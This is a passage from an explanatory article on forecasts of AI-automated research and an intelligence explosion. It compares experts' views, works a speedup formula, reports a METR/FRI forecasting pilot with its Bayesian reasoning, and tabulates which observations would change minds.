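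The formula leaves out experiments, which need chips as well as researchers. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses how AI researchers limited to small experiments might miss breakthroughs that pay off only in large models, such as the transformer. One of the speakers, Tom Davidson, built the probability model based on past research projects. He doubts that a shortage of data would stop the process. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is transforming research and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but doesn't think it will lead to a fast takeoff.

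Erdil's forecast has already moved towards Kokotajlo's. A 2025 interview with him and a colleague, also hosted by Patel, had the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades", but his median for full automation is now 2040. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any game sold on Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Success at either wouldn't show who is right about the loop, because Kokotajlo expects even more by then.

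### How much people still have to do

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They think the pace at which people and organisations change how they work will limit the speed of AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will.

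In a separate note, Narayanan argues that progress might not jump even if AI could do every task in most cognitive jobs. AI would take over whatever people understand well enough to specify, but people would still do the essential, hard-to-define work in between. He cites programming as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need programmers. New software comes out only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained.

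A standard formula shows how much a small human role could matter. Suppose people still do a share *h* of the research, measured by how long it used to take, and AI does the rest *s* times faster. Research as a whole then goes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times as fast. If *h* is 10%, the overall speed can never rise more than tenfold, however fast the AI is. If *h* is a third, the limit is threefold. Kokotajlo expects *h* to fall to zero within a few years, which removes the limit.

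Narayanan adds that keeping people involved is good because it lets them stay in control, and suggests that regulators focus on research loops with no people in them. The argument is partly a recommendation, which makes it weaker as a prediction, because a company racing its competitors might remove people from the process even if that is unwise.

### Results that would change minds

METR reports that it and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot in 2025 to test what evidence would change people's forecasts. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029, and how various hypothetical results would change their answers. They measured progress by effective compute, which counts both the computing used and the efficiency of the algorithms. Using twice the computing, with algorithms that need half as much for the same result,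 counts as a fourfold increase. Progress would count as tripling in speed if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew tenfold a year in that earlier period, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' 8%. Told to assume that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, they answered 20.5% and 18%. Most of the gap disappeared because the superforecasters moved. According to Bayes' rule, a result multiplies a probability by

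(chance of the result if progress triples) / (overall chance of the result).

For the superforecasters this ratio was 18/8, or 2.25. The top of the fraction can't exceed 100%, so the bottom can't exceed 44%. If we treat their medians as one person's beliefs, the superforecasters thought AI would probably not pass the month-long test. The experts may have hardly changed their estimates because they already expected AI to pass.

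Neither the expert forecasters nor the superforecasters thought AI beating people at RE-Bench, a set of research tasks lasting about a day, would mean much, because many participants expected that to happen by 2027 anyway. Agreement among a panel of experts that AI could replace human researchers had more effect, raising the expert forecasters' estimates above 50%, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

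The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The pilot also covered four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on that and doubted that AGI would change energy use so quickly.

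The pilot had only eight experts, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. All had some experience of forecasting AI, so they don't represent AI researchers in general. But the pilot is rare evidence of how forecasters think particular results would affect their forecasts. The first row of the table below comes from the pilot, and the others follow from the arguments each side has made.

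| Observation | Whose view it should change | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | Superforecasters | Faster progress becomes more likely |
| AI does all the research at a company for a year, but progress barely speeds up | Kokotajlo and Christiano | Later superintelligence |
| With the same chips, each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last | Erdil and Lambert | Earlier superintelligence |
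| The most expensive new models score higher on tests but no better on unfamiliar problems | Scaling maximalists | Later AGI |
| Most large firms hand whole departments to AI within a year or two of its being able to run them | Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan; economic sceptics | Faster effects on society |

A missed deadline may change minds less than people expect. Suppose a forecaster gives automated AI research a 55% chance of arriving in 2027, 25% in 2028 and 20% later. If 2027 passes without it, the chance for 2028 becomes 25/45, or 56%. The forecaster would again say it was slightly more likely than not to arrive in the coming year. That would be consistent with the original forecast, but to everyone else it would look like moving the date back again.

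The second and third observations would do the most to settle the argument between Kokotajlo and Erdil, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to make. Forethought notes that AI companies hold the data needed to settle these questions, and argues for publishing it. Until companies do, their employees could learn the answer months before anyone else.
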